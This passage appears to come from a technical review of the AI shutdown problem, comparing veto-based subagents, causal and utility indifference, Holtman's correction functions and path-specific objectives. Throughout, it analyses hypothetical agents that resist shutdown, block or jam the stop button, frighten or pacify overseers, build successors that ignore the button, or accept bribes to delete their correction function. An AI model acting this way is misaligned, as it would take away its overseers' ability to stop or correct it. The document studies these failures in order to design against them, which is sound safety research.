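Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, replace the weights with a negotiation between two subagents. One maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(press)], each given what it has observed. At every step the two must agree on an action, and if either vetoes, the agent takes some default action. The subagents can make binding contracts with each other.

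The most important contract concerns the button. The normal subagent plans as though the button will certainly not be pressed, so it agrees to give up all control if it is pressed. The shutdown subagent assumes the opposite and agrees to give up all control if there is no press. Once the button's state is settled, the subagent whose assumption was correct controls the agent completely.

Before that, the veto protects the shutdown function. Suppose the construction agent does nothing by default, and abandoning the half-built site would be slightly dangerous.

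| Plan | U_N under do(no press) | U_S under do(press) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | −5 |
| Build machines that obey the button | 99.99 | 0 |
| Build machines that ignore it | 100 | −1,000,000 |

The shutdown subagent vetoes the disobedient machines because they score lower on U_S than the default does. With fixed weights, a large enough gain in U_N could have outweighed the million. With a veto, no gain in U_N is enough unless the normal subagent also offers something that makes up for the loss as measured by U_S.

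Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their third claim, that the agent won't manipulate the button. A commenter tried to refute it with a case in which the two subagents seem to benefit from a plan about the button. The case has three equally likely scenarios. In the first, somebody presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. U_N and U_S are 0 in both. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6, and the subagents have to decide in advance whether the agent should then press it.

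| | Plan to press | Plan not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Normal subagent, conditioning | 0 | 3 |
| Shutdown subagent, conditioning | −3 | 0 |
| Normal subagent, intervening | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown subagent, intervening | −2 | −2 |

If the subagents conditioned, both would gain by keeping the button up. Because they intervene instead, the third scenario stays in both averages whatever the agent plans, so they have no shared reason to keep the button up. The commenter accepted that the objection had assumed conditioning. The mistake is useful because it shows that the intervention stops the agent from managing the news, which a veto alone would not do.

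Taylor's complaint about bets still applies, as Taylor noted in the comments. Wentworth and Lorell's first idea for a patch is to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money from the other two on an internal betting market. This should return the agent's odds to normal. They leave open whether it would also restore the agent's interest in the button.

The default action also causes a problem. If the default is to do nothing, the obvious safe choice, a shutdown subagent may prefer it to every alternative and veto them all, so the agent never does any work. Another commenter gave the example of an investment that costs 1 now and pays 10 at every later step. A subagent convinced that shutdown comes at step two would count only the cost. The reply was that U_S need not count those costs. That is correct, but the designers must still find a U_S that rewards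 both the agent's useful projects and shutting down.

Bargaining power is just as hard to specify. The designers would presumably want the normal subagent to get its way most of the time before a press, but a subagent that can veto everything can threaten to do so until it gets a larger share. Both subagents also have a motive to get rid of each other before the button's state is settled. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by assuming that neither can break out of the negotiation.

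They also want to extend the design beyond one press. For a button that somebody might press at any time, they add one subagent for each possible time of the first press and one for no press at all. Richer instructions would need one subagent for each possible sequence, so twenty yes-or-no instructions would require more than a million subagents. A commenter objected that with so many subagents, at least one would almost certainly veto any given plan. If each independently vetoed a plan with a probability of one in 100,000, the plan would have about a three in 100,000 chance of avoiding every veto.

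Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent doesn't try to keep the button working and doesn't particularly avoid killing the operators as a side effect of its plans. The shutdown subagent won't veto removing the button either, because it plans as though the button will be pressed regardless. Wentworth and Lorell hope that the normal subagent won't use resources to remove a button it expects nobody to press. Both subagents want the agent to read the button accurately, since each expects the reading to favour it, so they protect the wire from the button to the agent.

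### Setting the wish instead of the button

An agent that treats the button press as an outside intervention has no reason to keep the button working or to keep anyone able to press it. A designer can give it a reason by intervening earlier in the causal chain, on the overseer's wish to press the button.

*Stop button* (2021), by a pseudonymous writer called tailcalled, proposes the score

B under do(somebody tries to press) + U_N under do(nobody tries to press)

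where B is 1 if the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, and 0 otherwise. B takes the place of U_S. To earn it, the agent needs a world in which a person who wants to press the button can do so. Locking the button away lowers B. Pressing the button itself, when nobody wants that, lowers U_N. Persuading people to want or not want a press achieves nothing, because the supposition has already settled what they want.

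In the coin toss, suppose an overseer who wants to press the button succeeds 99% of the time. Watching the toss scores 0.99 + 5 = 5.99. The arm that presses on tails now scores very slightly more, because it presses the button for the overseer in half the runs, which raises B to 0.995, and a shutdown after tails loses nothing under U_N. An arm that presses whenever the overseer wants it to does better still, scoring 6. The agent therefore builds a machine that carries out the overseer's wish, which is roughly what a designer would hope for.

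Intervening on the wish can also remove the agent's motive to pacify people after the button is jammed. In the world that counts towards U_N, nobody wants to stop the agent, so nobody uses bombs. This depends on how broadly the designers define the wish. *Stop button* refers sometimes to trying to press the button and sometimes to wanting to. If the supposition removes only the attempt to press it, people who still want to stop the agent might go straight to using bombs, which would restore the agent's motive to pacify them.

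The proposal lists its own flaws. B is never certain, because a person might trip on the way to the button, so the agent has a reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want to press it. The agent also has a reason to keep people alive so that they can press the button, but not to make their lives good. If "nobody tries" refers to all of humanity, a single objector anywhere can stop the agent, and a narrower definition has to specify whose wish counts.

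Delegation is the worst of these flaws. B requires only the agent itself to shut down, not the drones it has sent out. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people press the button and the agent stops, but its drones go on to turn everybody into paperclips. Both parts of the score are still high. The agent could also build a copy without a button, press its own button and leave the copy to pursue U_N. Tailcalled suggests adding a measure of the agent's impact on the world. The fault seems to lie in B more than in the intervention, because a shutdown utility that penalised disobedient successors would give this agent the same reason to avoid creating them that the causally indifferent agent has.

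The sizes of the two terms also matter, because B is at most 1, while U_N might be much larger. Another commenter worried that the agent would then refuse to shut down until it had ruled out a faked camera image or an accidental press. If U_N is worth 1,000, the agent should shut down only once it is more than 99.9% sure that somebody really wants it to.

### Wishes with causes

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, questioned whether the agent could tell an imposed wish from an ordinary one, and what it would do if it could. Suppose that on Monday the agent's prospects collapse, and a guaranteed B of 1 looks better than anything it can get from U_N. It might then frighten people into wanting to press the button. The design is meant to prevent this by counting only wishes that come from outside the causal order. On Tuesday the agent starts killing everyone because U_N requires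 it, and people who see this want to stop it. That wish also has ordinary causes, so by Monday's logic the agent learns nothing from it and may as well keep people away from the button. Soares asked how a wish that the agent has provoked can be a reason to shut down on Tuesday without having been a reason to provoke it on Monday.

In Tailcalled's reply, the designers train the agent in a simulated world with a replaceable model of how people behave. In some runs people come to want the button pressed whatever the agent does, and in the others they never do. Frightening them doesn't change what they want in either kind of run, so training doesn't reward it. Locking the door fails whenever people want to press the button, even if the agent has given them every reason to. The trained agent should therefore treat a wish to press as a sign of which kind of run it is in, whatever caused the wish.

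Soares then described an agent that exploits this. It begins each run by frightening people and watches whether they try to press the button. If they don't, it knows they never will in that run, so it can pursue U_N and ignore shutdown. Tailcalled answered that the wish to press the button might arise partway through a run, so early calm would prove nothing. Soares showed that this creates a different problem if the wish is fixed at a random moment, with a half-life of one year. During the first few days that moment has probably not come, so a person reaching for the button is poor evidence about the final wish, and the agent resists. Tailcalled then changed the definition so that a single attempt to press the button, at any time, puts the agent in a shutdown run.

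Soares and Tailcalled disagreed most about what the agent would learn. In training, people's desire to stop the agent never depends on its behaviour. In the real world it does, and Soares expected a capable agent to notice. Everything else it has observed obeys ordinary cause and effect, so it would treat this exception as a feature of training and conclude that training was over once people started reacting to its behaviour. After that, its behaviour would be unpredictable. Tailcalled admitted to having underestimated this objection, but pointed out that an agent which shuts down soon after an attempt has little time to collect evidence against what it learned. Tailcalled later argued that a neural network would learn the exception because it was present in every run.

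Soares has the stronger argument here, at least for the agents the design is meant for. Most useful work involves predicting how people will react, and an agent that is otherwise good at this would get this one thing wrong only if something reliably prevented it from correcting the error.

Setting training aside, Soares came to a more favourable view. Suppose an agent's utility is B if people's desire to shut it down ever passes some threshold and U_N if it never does, and the agent is certain that this desire varies over time independently of its own behaviour. Such an agent has no reason to hide from people that its purposes conflict with theirs, which Soares counted as real progress. Tailcalled objected that if the desire goes up and down at random for ever, it will almost surely pass the threshold eventually, so the agent might as well press the button now.

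Intervening on the wish to press the button also leads the agent to accept bad bets, and these are worse. Soares suggested betting with the agent on whether people will want to shut it down the moment it starts acting frighteningly. Tailcalled imagined a $100,000 wager about what would happen if the agent did something very unsafe. The agent expects to win such bets because it believes that its conduct doesn't affect whether people want to stop it. When the intervention was on the button, the agent misjudged a piece of machinery, but now it misjudges how people respond to danger, and somebody can pay it to put them in danger.

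Tailcalled's follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, goes further and proposes rewarding the agent for a causal connection from people's choices to outcomes, instead of for the outcomes themselves.

### Asking what people would have chosen anyway

An indifferent agent gives great weight to worlds in which people try to change its goal and fail. In these peculiar worlds, people panic, try again and wonder how something so improbable could have happened. Stuart Armstrong's alternative, stratified indifference, sorts worlds by what people would have chosen if the agent had taken some default action. It then judges each world by that choice, without supposing that the button is jammed.

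Say that people will give the agent either goal u or goal v. The agent scores an action a by

P(u | default) · E[u | a, in worlds where people would have chosen u] + P(v | default) · E[v | a, in worlds where people would have chosen v]

This is a case-by-case counterfactual, since it asks what people would have chosen in that same world under the default.

In Armstrong's example, people are equally likely to choose goal u or goal v, and the agent holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise the value of whichever goal people have chosen to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. The agent could force people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Conditional on people choosing u, u is then certain to be worth 1, and with a correction term that equalises the two cases, the agent values this strategy at 1. Stratified indifference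 assigns the strategy a different value.

| | Default | Force u only on a win |
|---|---|---|
| Expected u, where people would have chosen u | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected v, where people would have chosen v | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.325 | 0.3 |

The agent gains nothing from the trick in the first row. In the second, the trick makes the agent use its gains to increase u in worlds that it still judges by v. The score depends on which worlds the agent has moved from one choice to the other. Armstrong stresses that it doesn't penalise the outcome itself. If an action raised u to 1 and fixed v at 0.5, while people independently became less likely to choose u, it would score 0.75.

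In the example of the coin and the arm, if the default is to watch the toss, nobody presses the button. The agent therefore evaluates every world by U_N, and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. The agent also doesn't have to account for furious people in front of a jammed button, because it never supposes that the button has failed.

The default is also the design's weak point. A commenter described overseers who are either patient or impatient, where only the impatient ones would shut down an agent that does nothing. The agent tries to find out which kind it has, and shuts down if they are impatient. If they are patient, it treats running as permitted and may ignore a shutdown signal that its own behaviour has provoked. Suppose a plan worth 10 by U_N will alarm a patient overseer into pressing the button, which would reduce the plan's value to 0. Blocking the signal reduces the value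 by only 0.5, leaving 9.5, so the agent blocks it. The design therefore discounts presses made in response to the agent's behaviour, which are most of the presses that matter. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent has no particular incentive to keep the mechanism through which people choose its goal, since it only tries to learn what they would have chosen.

### What lies upstream

A shutdown starts with something the agent does. The overseer sees it, judges it, wants to press the button and reaches for it, and a signal travels from the button to the agent. If a designer intervenes at one link in this chain, the agent has a reason to preserve the links after it but not the links before it.

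| What the agent supposes | What it has a reason to protect | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| The button is up or down | the signal from the button, its own ability to shut down | the button, people's access to it, their lives |
| People do or don't want to press | the button and people's access to it | what people know, and how well they judge it |
| People choose as they would have under the default | its knowledge of that choice | any response to what it actually does |

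Intervening on the wish to press the button, rather than on the button itself, protects more of the causal chain that leads to shutdown, but it gives the agent a false belief about people rather than about a mechanism. Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer well informed.

Carey and Everitt construct a case in which causal indifference leads to harm. Their proof that causal indifference works assumes that the agent will leave its overseer vigilant, and here it doesn't. The overseer prefers shutdown in half of all runs and requests it in exactly those runs, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask. Manipulation also earns the agent a small reward unrelated to shutdown. The agent evaluates its actions as if the request were set from outside, so its score includes this reward but not the effect of missed requests. It therefore manipulates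 the overseer and then obeys whatever request it gets. The overseer's expected utility is −1/4, and they would have done better to switch the agent off at the start.

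## Correction functions computed with causal counterfactuals

Causal indifference stops the agent from managing the news, but the agent then plans as though nothing in the world determined whether the button is pressed. A designer can instead keep the actual probability of a press in the agent's calculation, as utility indifference does, and use causal reasoning only to calculate the agent's compensation.

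### Paying the average

An online comment by Nate Soares gives one way to do this. The agent's utility is

- U_N(a1, o, a2) + E[U_S | do(press)] if the overseer does not press the button
- U_S(a1, o, a2) + E[U_N | do(no press)] if the overseer does

In each case, the agent also receives what it could have expected in the other case. Both expectations have to be calculated assuming the first action a1, as in the original correction function f.

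The figures that follow apply this formula to the coin toss, with U_S always 0, and are not Soares's own. Watching the toss is still worth 5. If the agent builds the arm that presses the button on tails, it gets 10 on heads. On tails it gets E[U_N | do(no press)], which is 5 because holding the button up doesn't affect the coin. The arm is therefore worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

Under the original f, the arm was worth 10, so intervening halves the incentive but doesn't remove it. The agent would still give up almost 2.5 units of U_N to have the arm. It would give up as much to remove a mechanism that presses the button on heads, since that mechanism lowers the value of the toss to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. The arm presses the button only in bad runs, but the agent is compensated for those runs with an average that includes the good ones.

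Using causal counterfactuals mostly removes the incentive to take wild gambles. As long as no outcome is worth less than 0, a plan's score is at most twice its true average value, because the runs without a press contribute at most that average and the compensation adds at most the same amount again. The project that yields 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand, combined with an arm that presses the button on failure, now scores 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1, or about 2, instead of the 1,000 it scored under the original f.

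### Paying what this run would have earned

The remaining incentive disappears if the compensation is a case-by-case counterfactual, meaning what this particular run would have earned without a press. A run with tails would have earned 0, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

The three kinds of compensation can also be compared on two earlier examples. In the first, the agent commits to wrecking a laboratory if a coin lands tails, so that the overseer will respond by pressing the button. In the second, the overseer tries to press the button in 10% of runs and would use bombs if the button jammed. The agent can give up 0.5 utility to pacify people in advance.

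| Plan | Original f (conditional average) | Average under do(no press) | What this run would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Wreck the laboratory on tails | 8.9 | −17.8 | −45 |
| Leave people alone | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Pacify them | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Case-by-case compensation does best in the arm example and worst in the bombs example. Averaging what every run would have earned without a press gives E[U_N | do(no press)], so before a press, an agent compensated case by case behaves like a causally indifferent agent that puts nearly all its weight on U_N. It pacifies people in case the button jams, and it accepts the bookmaker's bet on a jammed button. An agent that receives the average under do(no press) values that bet at −0.79 and turns it down, because it gives the runs without a press their real weight.

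### Compensation at the moment of the change

A correction function can use an average of what the agent would have earned, as long as the average covers only runs that the agent cannot tell apart when the button is pressed. Calculating the amount for one particular run seems to require equations for individual cases, which a designer may not have.

The corrective reward of Armstrong and O'Rourke works this way. Their agent maximises a reward R up to some time t and a different reward R′ afterwards. Just after the change, it receives

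C = V*(R, history so far) − V(R′, history so far)

where V* is the most R it could expect from that history and V is the R′ it expects under its own policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent's choices are then optimal for R before the change and for R′ after it. The proof relies on the fact that what the agent expects of R′ now is the average of what it will expect later. Before the change, the R′ it looks forward to therefore cancels against the R′ that C will subtract, and only R is left.

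In the coin toss, the history already includes tails when the arm presses the button, so the compensation is 0 and the arm is worth 5. If the agent never sees the coin but knows how the arm works, the press reveals tails, so the history has to include the press. If the history stopped just before the press, the compensation would again be the average of 5, and the arm would again be worth 7.5.

This is one calculation in which a designer wants to treat the press as evidence. In the hidden-fault example, the overseer presses the button in 26% of runs. Without the press, those runs would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.35, while the others succeed with a probability of 0.88. Compensating the agent at 0.35 when the button is pressed gives 0.26 × 0.35 + 0.74 × 0.88, or about 0.74, which is the value under do(no press). The designer doesn't need to know whether any single run would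 have failed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the calculation must use the agent's own probabilities, even where these differ from the true ones. If an outside calculation gives the agent 8 for a run it expected to be worth 10, the agent has a reason to prevent the button press. If the calculation gives it 12, the agent has a reason to cause the press.

### A car factory with a button

Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem covers a change at a fixed time. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) extends the method to a button that people might press at any step, and tests it in a simulated car factory. The agent builds ten cars per step. A petrol car scores 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always scores 1. If the agent doesn't lobby them, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and spend the difference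 on lobbying for an earlier or later press.

Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay whenever it has any power to do so. Raising the score of an electric car after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent delays the press and at 2.5 it hurries it along. Holtman's correction function works out the right balance when the press comes:

f_c = V(U_N) − V(U_S)

The first term is what an agent with U_N would go on to earn from the present state of the world, and the second is what an agent with U_S would earn. With this correction, the agent doesn't lobby at any of the strengths tested.

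Starting from the present state is important. The original f goes back to the action before the press and conditions on no press following it, which leaves f undefined when a press is certain. Holtman's simulator used zero in those cases, and the agent lobbied. Holtman also tried a version without the conditions that still starts one step back. In that version, if the last action was lobbying, its nine petrol cars count as +18 in one term and −18 in the other, so the press brings a bonus of 36. Because the agent discounts later rewards, it brings the press forward to collect the bonus sooner if it is a powerful lobbyist.

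Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm. A win doubles one step's output, while a loss reduces it to nothing and makes the arm press the button. With the original f, the agent gambled at every probability of winning tested, from 0.3 to 0.7. With f_c, it refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled above that. Its choice now depends on the odds, as it should, but the arm's involvement has no effect on that choice. Holtman counts this as a failure of D3 and proposes ensuring that building an arm takes resources.

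### What Holtman proves

Under three assumptions, Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the press and a U_S-maximiser after it:

- The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
- Outcomes score the same whichever reward function the agent holds.
- Nothing else in the world reacts to which reward function it holds.

The proof covers D1 and D5. For D2 and D3, Holtman relies on engineers to make interfering with the button require substantial resources, and on U_N giving the agent no other reason to interfere.

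The first assumption fails if somebody can bribe the agent. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars in exchange for deleting its correction function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then it lobbies. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it takes a bribe of about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent, but Holtman warns that a very high penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself and leave it open to threats.

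If the third assumption fails, the agent can benefit from what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a device that detects any agent with only U_S and cripples that agent's production of electric cars. The device never harms the real agent, which still has the full combined function after a press, but it lowers the V(U_S) that f_c subtracts and so increases the compensation. Holtman found this problem while trying to complete the proof, and designed a second correction function in which the imagined agents physically hold the same reward function as the real one. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Holtman's approach has difficulty with worlds that contain the agent or its shutdown signals. This seems to describe the third assumption fairly. The second design no longer needs that assumption, but it still needs a version of the first.

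The corrected agent also wastes effort, even though it knows exactly when the button press will come. In one simulation, it gives up a step's production to improve the petrol line immediately before the press and never uses the improvement. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a related "bureaucratic blindness" in a safety layer that lets people keep revising the agent's goal. It reports that the layer partly, and only sometimes fully, suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people.

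### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gets this behaviour without compensation by giving the agent two models. The learning world describes the agent's real surroundings, including the button. The planning world uses what the agent has learned about those surroundings, but the designers edit it so that pressing the button has no effect on what the agent can do next. The agent finds the best plan for the planning world and carries out the plan's first action in the real world. A separate rule makes the agent do nothing once somebody presses the real button.

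The same method works for a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. Suppose an agent rewarded for paperclips can either make ten of them or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. If it plans with an accurate model, it types in the new function and has a strong motive to remove anyone in its way. If it plans with the edited model, in which the current function determines the reward at every future step, it gains nothing by typing in a new one, so it makes paperclips. Holtman reports that this agent behaves exactly like an earlier one built with a balancing term, and argues that the two-model version makes the agent's safety properties easier to see.

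In the coin toss, the arm is worth 5 in the planning world because pressing the button there changes nothing. The edit removes the arrow leading out of the button, whereas do(no press) removes the arrows leading into it, so people in the planning world can press the button and watch it fail. In an earlier simulation of Holtman's, they end up physically attacking the agent, much as Yudkowsky's bomb example suggests.

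Holtman claims only to remove the direct incentive to control the button. An agent might still plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and first block their access to the button because it expects the threat to work better that way. Holtman's partial remedy is an interlock that stops the agent if its expected utility rises above a set limit, as it might if coercion looked very likely to succeed. The agent might also dismantle the button's terminal for its metal, so Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap that is easier to get nearby.

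### Learners that overlook interruptions

The agents discussed so far start with a model of the button. A learning agent might instead discover from experience that interruptions reduce its reward, and start avoiding the places where they happen. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where people interrupt the agent by temporarily overriding its actions.

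An agent's learning rule determines whether it learns to avoid interruptions. Suppose a robot can take a corridor that leads to a reward of 10, but people stop it there on half its trips, leaving it with 0. Another route always earns 8. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values each state by the best action available there, so it keeps valuing the corridor at 10. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so it comes to value the corridor at 5 and the robot switches to the other route.

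Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a corrective reward lets Sarsa learn as if nobody had interrupted the robot. After an interruption, the algorithm adds the value of the action the robot would have chosen, minus the value of the action that people imposed. Q-learning needs no correction, because its update rule already uses the value of the best action.

These agents are interruptible because their learning rules ignore interruptions, which a more capable agent is unlikely to do. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent can't modify itself and don't consider one that understands how being switched off would affect its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that their guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of long training.

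### Alice, Bob and the claim of a full solution

According to a recent online comment, utility indifference, with a known tweak to avoid managing the news, "fully solves" the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's. When somebody presses it, a device works out how long each journey would take from Bob's position and adjusts his pay to keep his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from Tower Bridge and 30 from St Paul's, he gets an extra £10.

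This compensates Bob at the moment of the change, which stops him from managing the news. He would gain nothing by arranging for a press whenever traffic blocked his way, because the device would include the traffic in its calculation. But the device needs all of Bob's information. If he has just seen that a closed road puts the bridge 50 minutes away, and the device still uses 20, a press would be worth £30 to him. The example also doesn't specify what Alice would do if she pressed the button and Bob kept walking to the bridge. If the calculation has to include her reaction, Bob has a reason to pacify her in advance.

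The comment acknowledges that Bob won't prepare for a change of destination. He could take a route that passes close to both landmarks and adds one minute to his walk, but he won't lengthen the walk by even a second to prepare. By the same reasoning, he should throw away his radio receiver if doing so would let him walk slightly faster and the device would compensate him for never reaching the cathedral.

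The claim is therefore largely right about Bob's incentive to press the button or prevent a press, provided that the compensation is accurate. But the compensation doesn't solve Soares and colleagues' shutdown problem, which also requires the agent to preserve its shutdown function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five desiderata across a certain class of environments, in which the agent can permanently replace its later rewards with a high constant. Holtman's agent should avoid doing this because it judges the future by its present reward function, so its difficulty with successors is the stronger objection.

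### Do successors still lose their shutdown function?

Whether causal counterfactuals help depends on how the formula treats U_S. Computing both terms of f by intervening doesn't help on its own. In the construction example, f still offsets the loss of a million under U_S from building machines that ignore the button, so the agent builds them.

Soares's formula gives a different result because it adds the expected U_S to the unpressed case instead of subtracting it from the pressed one. Obedient machines are worth 99.99 whether or not a press comes, and disobedient ones about −999,900. The agent builds obedient machines. When presses are independent of everything else, the formula reduces to

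E[U_N | do(no press); a1] + E[U_S | do(press); a1]

which is causal indifference in the unweighted form that Carey and Everitt use. Like other agents with fixed weights, this one may sacrifice too much U_N to prepare for an unlikely press, so it departs from D5. Making both added terms case-by-case would also remove the incentive to build the arm, but the agent would then be causally indifferent in every situation and would share that design's problems with jammed buttons.

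Holtman's correction protects the agent's own reward function but not its surroundings. The function f_c subtracts V(U_S), the value an agent with an intact U_S would achieve. If the agent corrupts its own U_S, it will do worse than that after a press, and f_c won't compensate for the loss. Holtman proves that the agent therefore has a reason to keep U_S intact whenever a press is possible. Damage to the world would hurt the intact agent just as much, so f_c compensates for it. In one simulation, the agent won't give up a single car to save its electric production line, and soon after the press it has nothing useful it can do.

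Online critics and defenders of Holtman's design have disagreed about whether the agent will build successors that ignore the button. A critic argued that the agent would actively prefer a machine that makes petrol cars forever to one that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulation, in which the agent is indifferent between two equally expensive assistants, only one of which stops when the agent tells it to.

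Both seem to be right about their own example. To compute V(U_N), the agent imagines continuing with U_N after the press. It would then never tell the assistant to stop, so the assistant's obedience doesn't lower V(U_N). The critic's machine reacts to the button directly, so it switches to electric cars even in the imagined continuation, which lowers V(U_N). The agent therefore prefers the machine that doesn't switch. Even with the assistants, indifference is weak protection, because the agent would leave out the stop function if doing so saved anything at all.

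To fix this, Holtman puts a floor under U_S. At every step, including the imagined ones, the agent loses 10,000 if an agent with U_S could no longer earn at least 5 from that point. The penalty doesn't depend on when the button is pressed, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the floor, the simulated agent gives up a car to protect the electric line and builds the assistant that can be stopped. The floor should also reverse the choice in the critic's example, because the petrol machine never reaches it, while the other machine rises above it after the button is pressed.

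A floor protects only what U_S measures. Holtman's U_S counts finished cars, so an assistant that makes only petrol engines could go on making them after the button press without lowering U_S. For such cases, Holtman hopes that capable agents will prefer assistants they can redirect. They may, but an assistant that obeys its maker need not obey the overseer. By 2021, Holtman described the general problem of stopping every subagent as unsolved. Carey and Everitt's proof that utility indifference works has a similar limit, since it assumes that the agent, including any subagents, will still be able to obey a shutdown request whatever it did beforehand.

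## Definitions by causal influence: control incentives, obedience and vigilance

Utility indifference, causal indifference and Holtman's correction each specify what an agent should maximise, and examples such as the coin and the arm show where each one fails. Causal models also let a designer state what these methods are supposed to achieve. The designer can require that the agent have no incentive to influence its overseer's instruction, or that the agent, whatever its incentives, obey an overseer who can still tell when to stop it.

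### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses structural causal influence models to analyse agents. In these models, each variable other than the agent's decisions is a function of its direct causes and its own chance factor. The decisions have no function until the agent chooses a policy. The modeller marks some variables as utilities, and the agent chooses a policy that maximises their expected sum. Adding this policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, which supports conditioning, interventions and counterfactuals about individual cases.

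One of their examples is a recommender system that selects posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and indirectly by changing the user's opinions.

The system has an **instrumental control incentive** on a variable X if, under every optimal policy and given what the system observes,

E[U with X as it would have been under another decision d] ≠ E[U]

for some d. To compute the left-hand side, one works out what X would have been under d, then sets X to that value while leaving the actual decision in place. Suppose polarising posts get 0.6 clicks per view from a user whose opinions they have changed, but would get 0.4 from the same user with the opinions that neutral posts would have left. Swapping in those opinions lowers the expected number of clicks by 0.2, so the system has a control incentive on opinions.

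The graph alone can often rule out a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Allows" means that some choice of numbers would produce the incentive, so finding such a chain doesn't establish whether the incentive is present or how strong it is.

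The test also suggests that designers could fix this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing those opinions, but it would still have a reason to show posts that the user likes.

### Ignoring one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this repair into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. A **path-specific objective** scores an action a by

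E[U under a, with the delicate part as it would have been under a default action]

The agent gets no credit for anything it achieves through the delicate part, so it has no control incentive there.

The test case is an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent that plans as though the person will stay where they are expects no reward from the short way, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

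Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably is one in the ice cream example. When they made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the gap. By the same reasoning, an agent that accidentally broke its shutdown button would plan around the broken button and have no particular reason to repair it.

In the shutdown problem, the delicate part is the overseer's instruction. Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, one that blocks the path from the agent's first decision to the instruction. The general formula differs only in using the instruction that the default action would have produced in the same run, whereas causal indifference sets the instruction with fixed weights, whatever else is happening. The general formula therefore resembles Armstrong's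 stratified indifference and likewise gives the agent no reason to build the arm if the default is to watch the coin toss.

Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't without further assumptions identify the path-specific effects that the general formula requires. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part tends to change, or freezing that part at its present value.

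Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers whether designers could extract the knowledge from the agent itself. A theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its environment. Carey points out that real systems don't cope with every change, and that their knowledge may be spread over millions of weights. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to know what would have happened in a particular run, which the general formula requires.

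### No incentive to influence, and no influence

An agent with no control incentive on the instruction may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues show this kind of effect in a simulated recommender, where users who get good recommendations return more often and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the recommender benefits.

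Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One example can show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

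Carey defines a separate **impact incentive** for side effects. An agent has one if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, for whatever reason. An impact incentive is possible whenever both the variable and a utility are downstream of the decision in the graph, even if no path to the utility runs through the variable. It is therefore much harder to rule out than a control incentive, because nearly everything a capable agent does could affect its overseer somehow.

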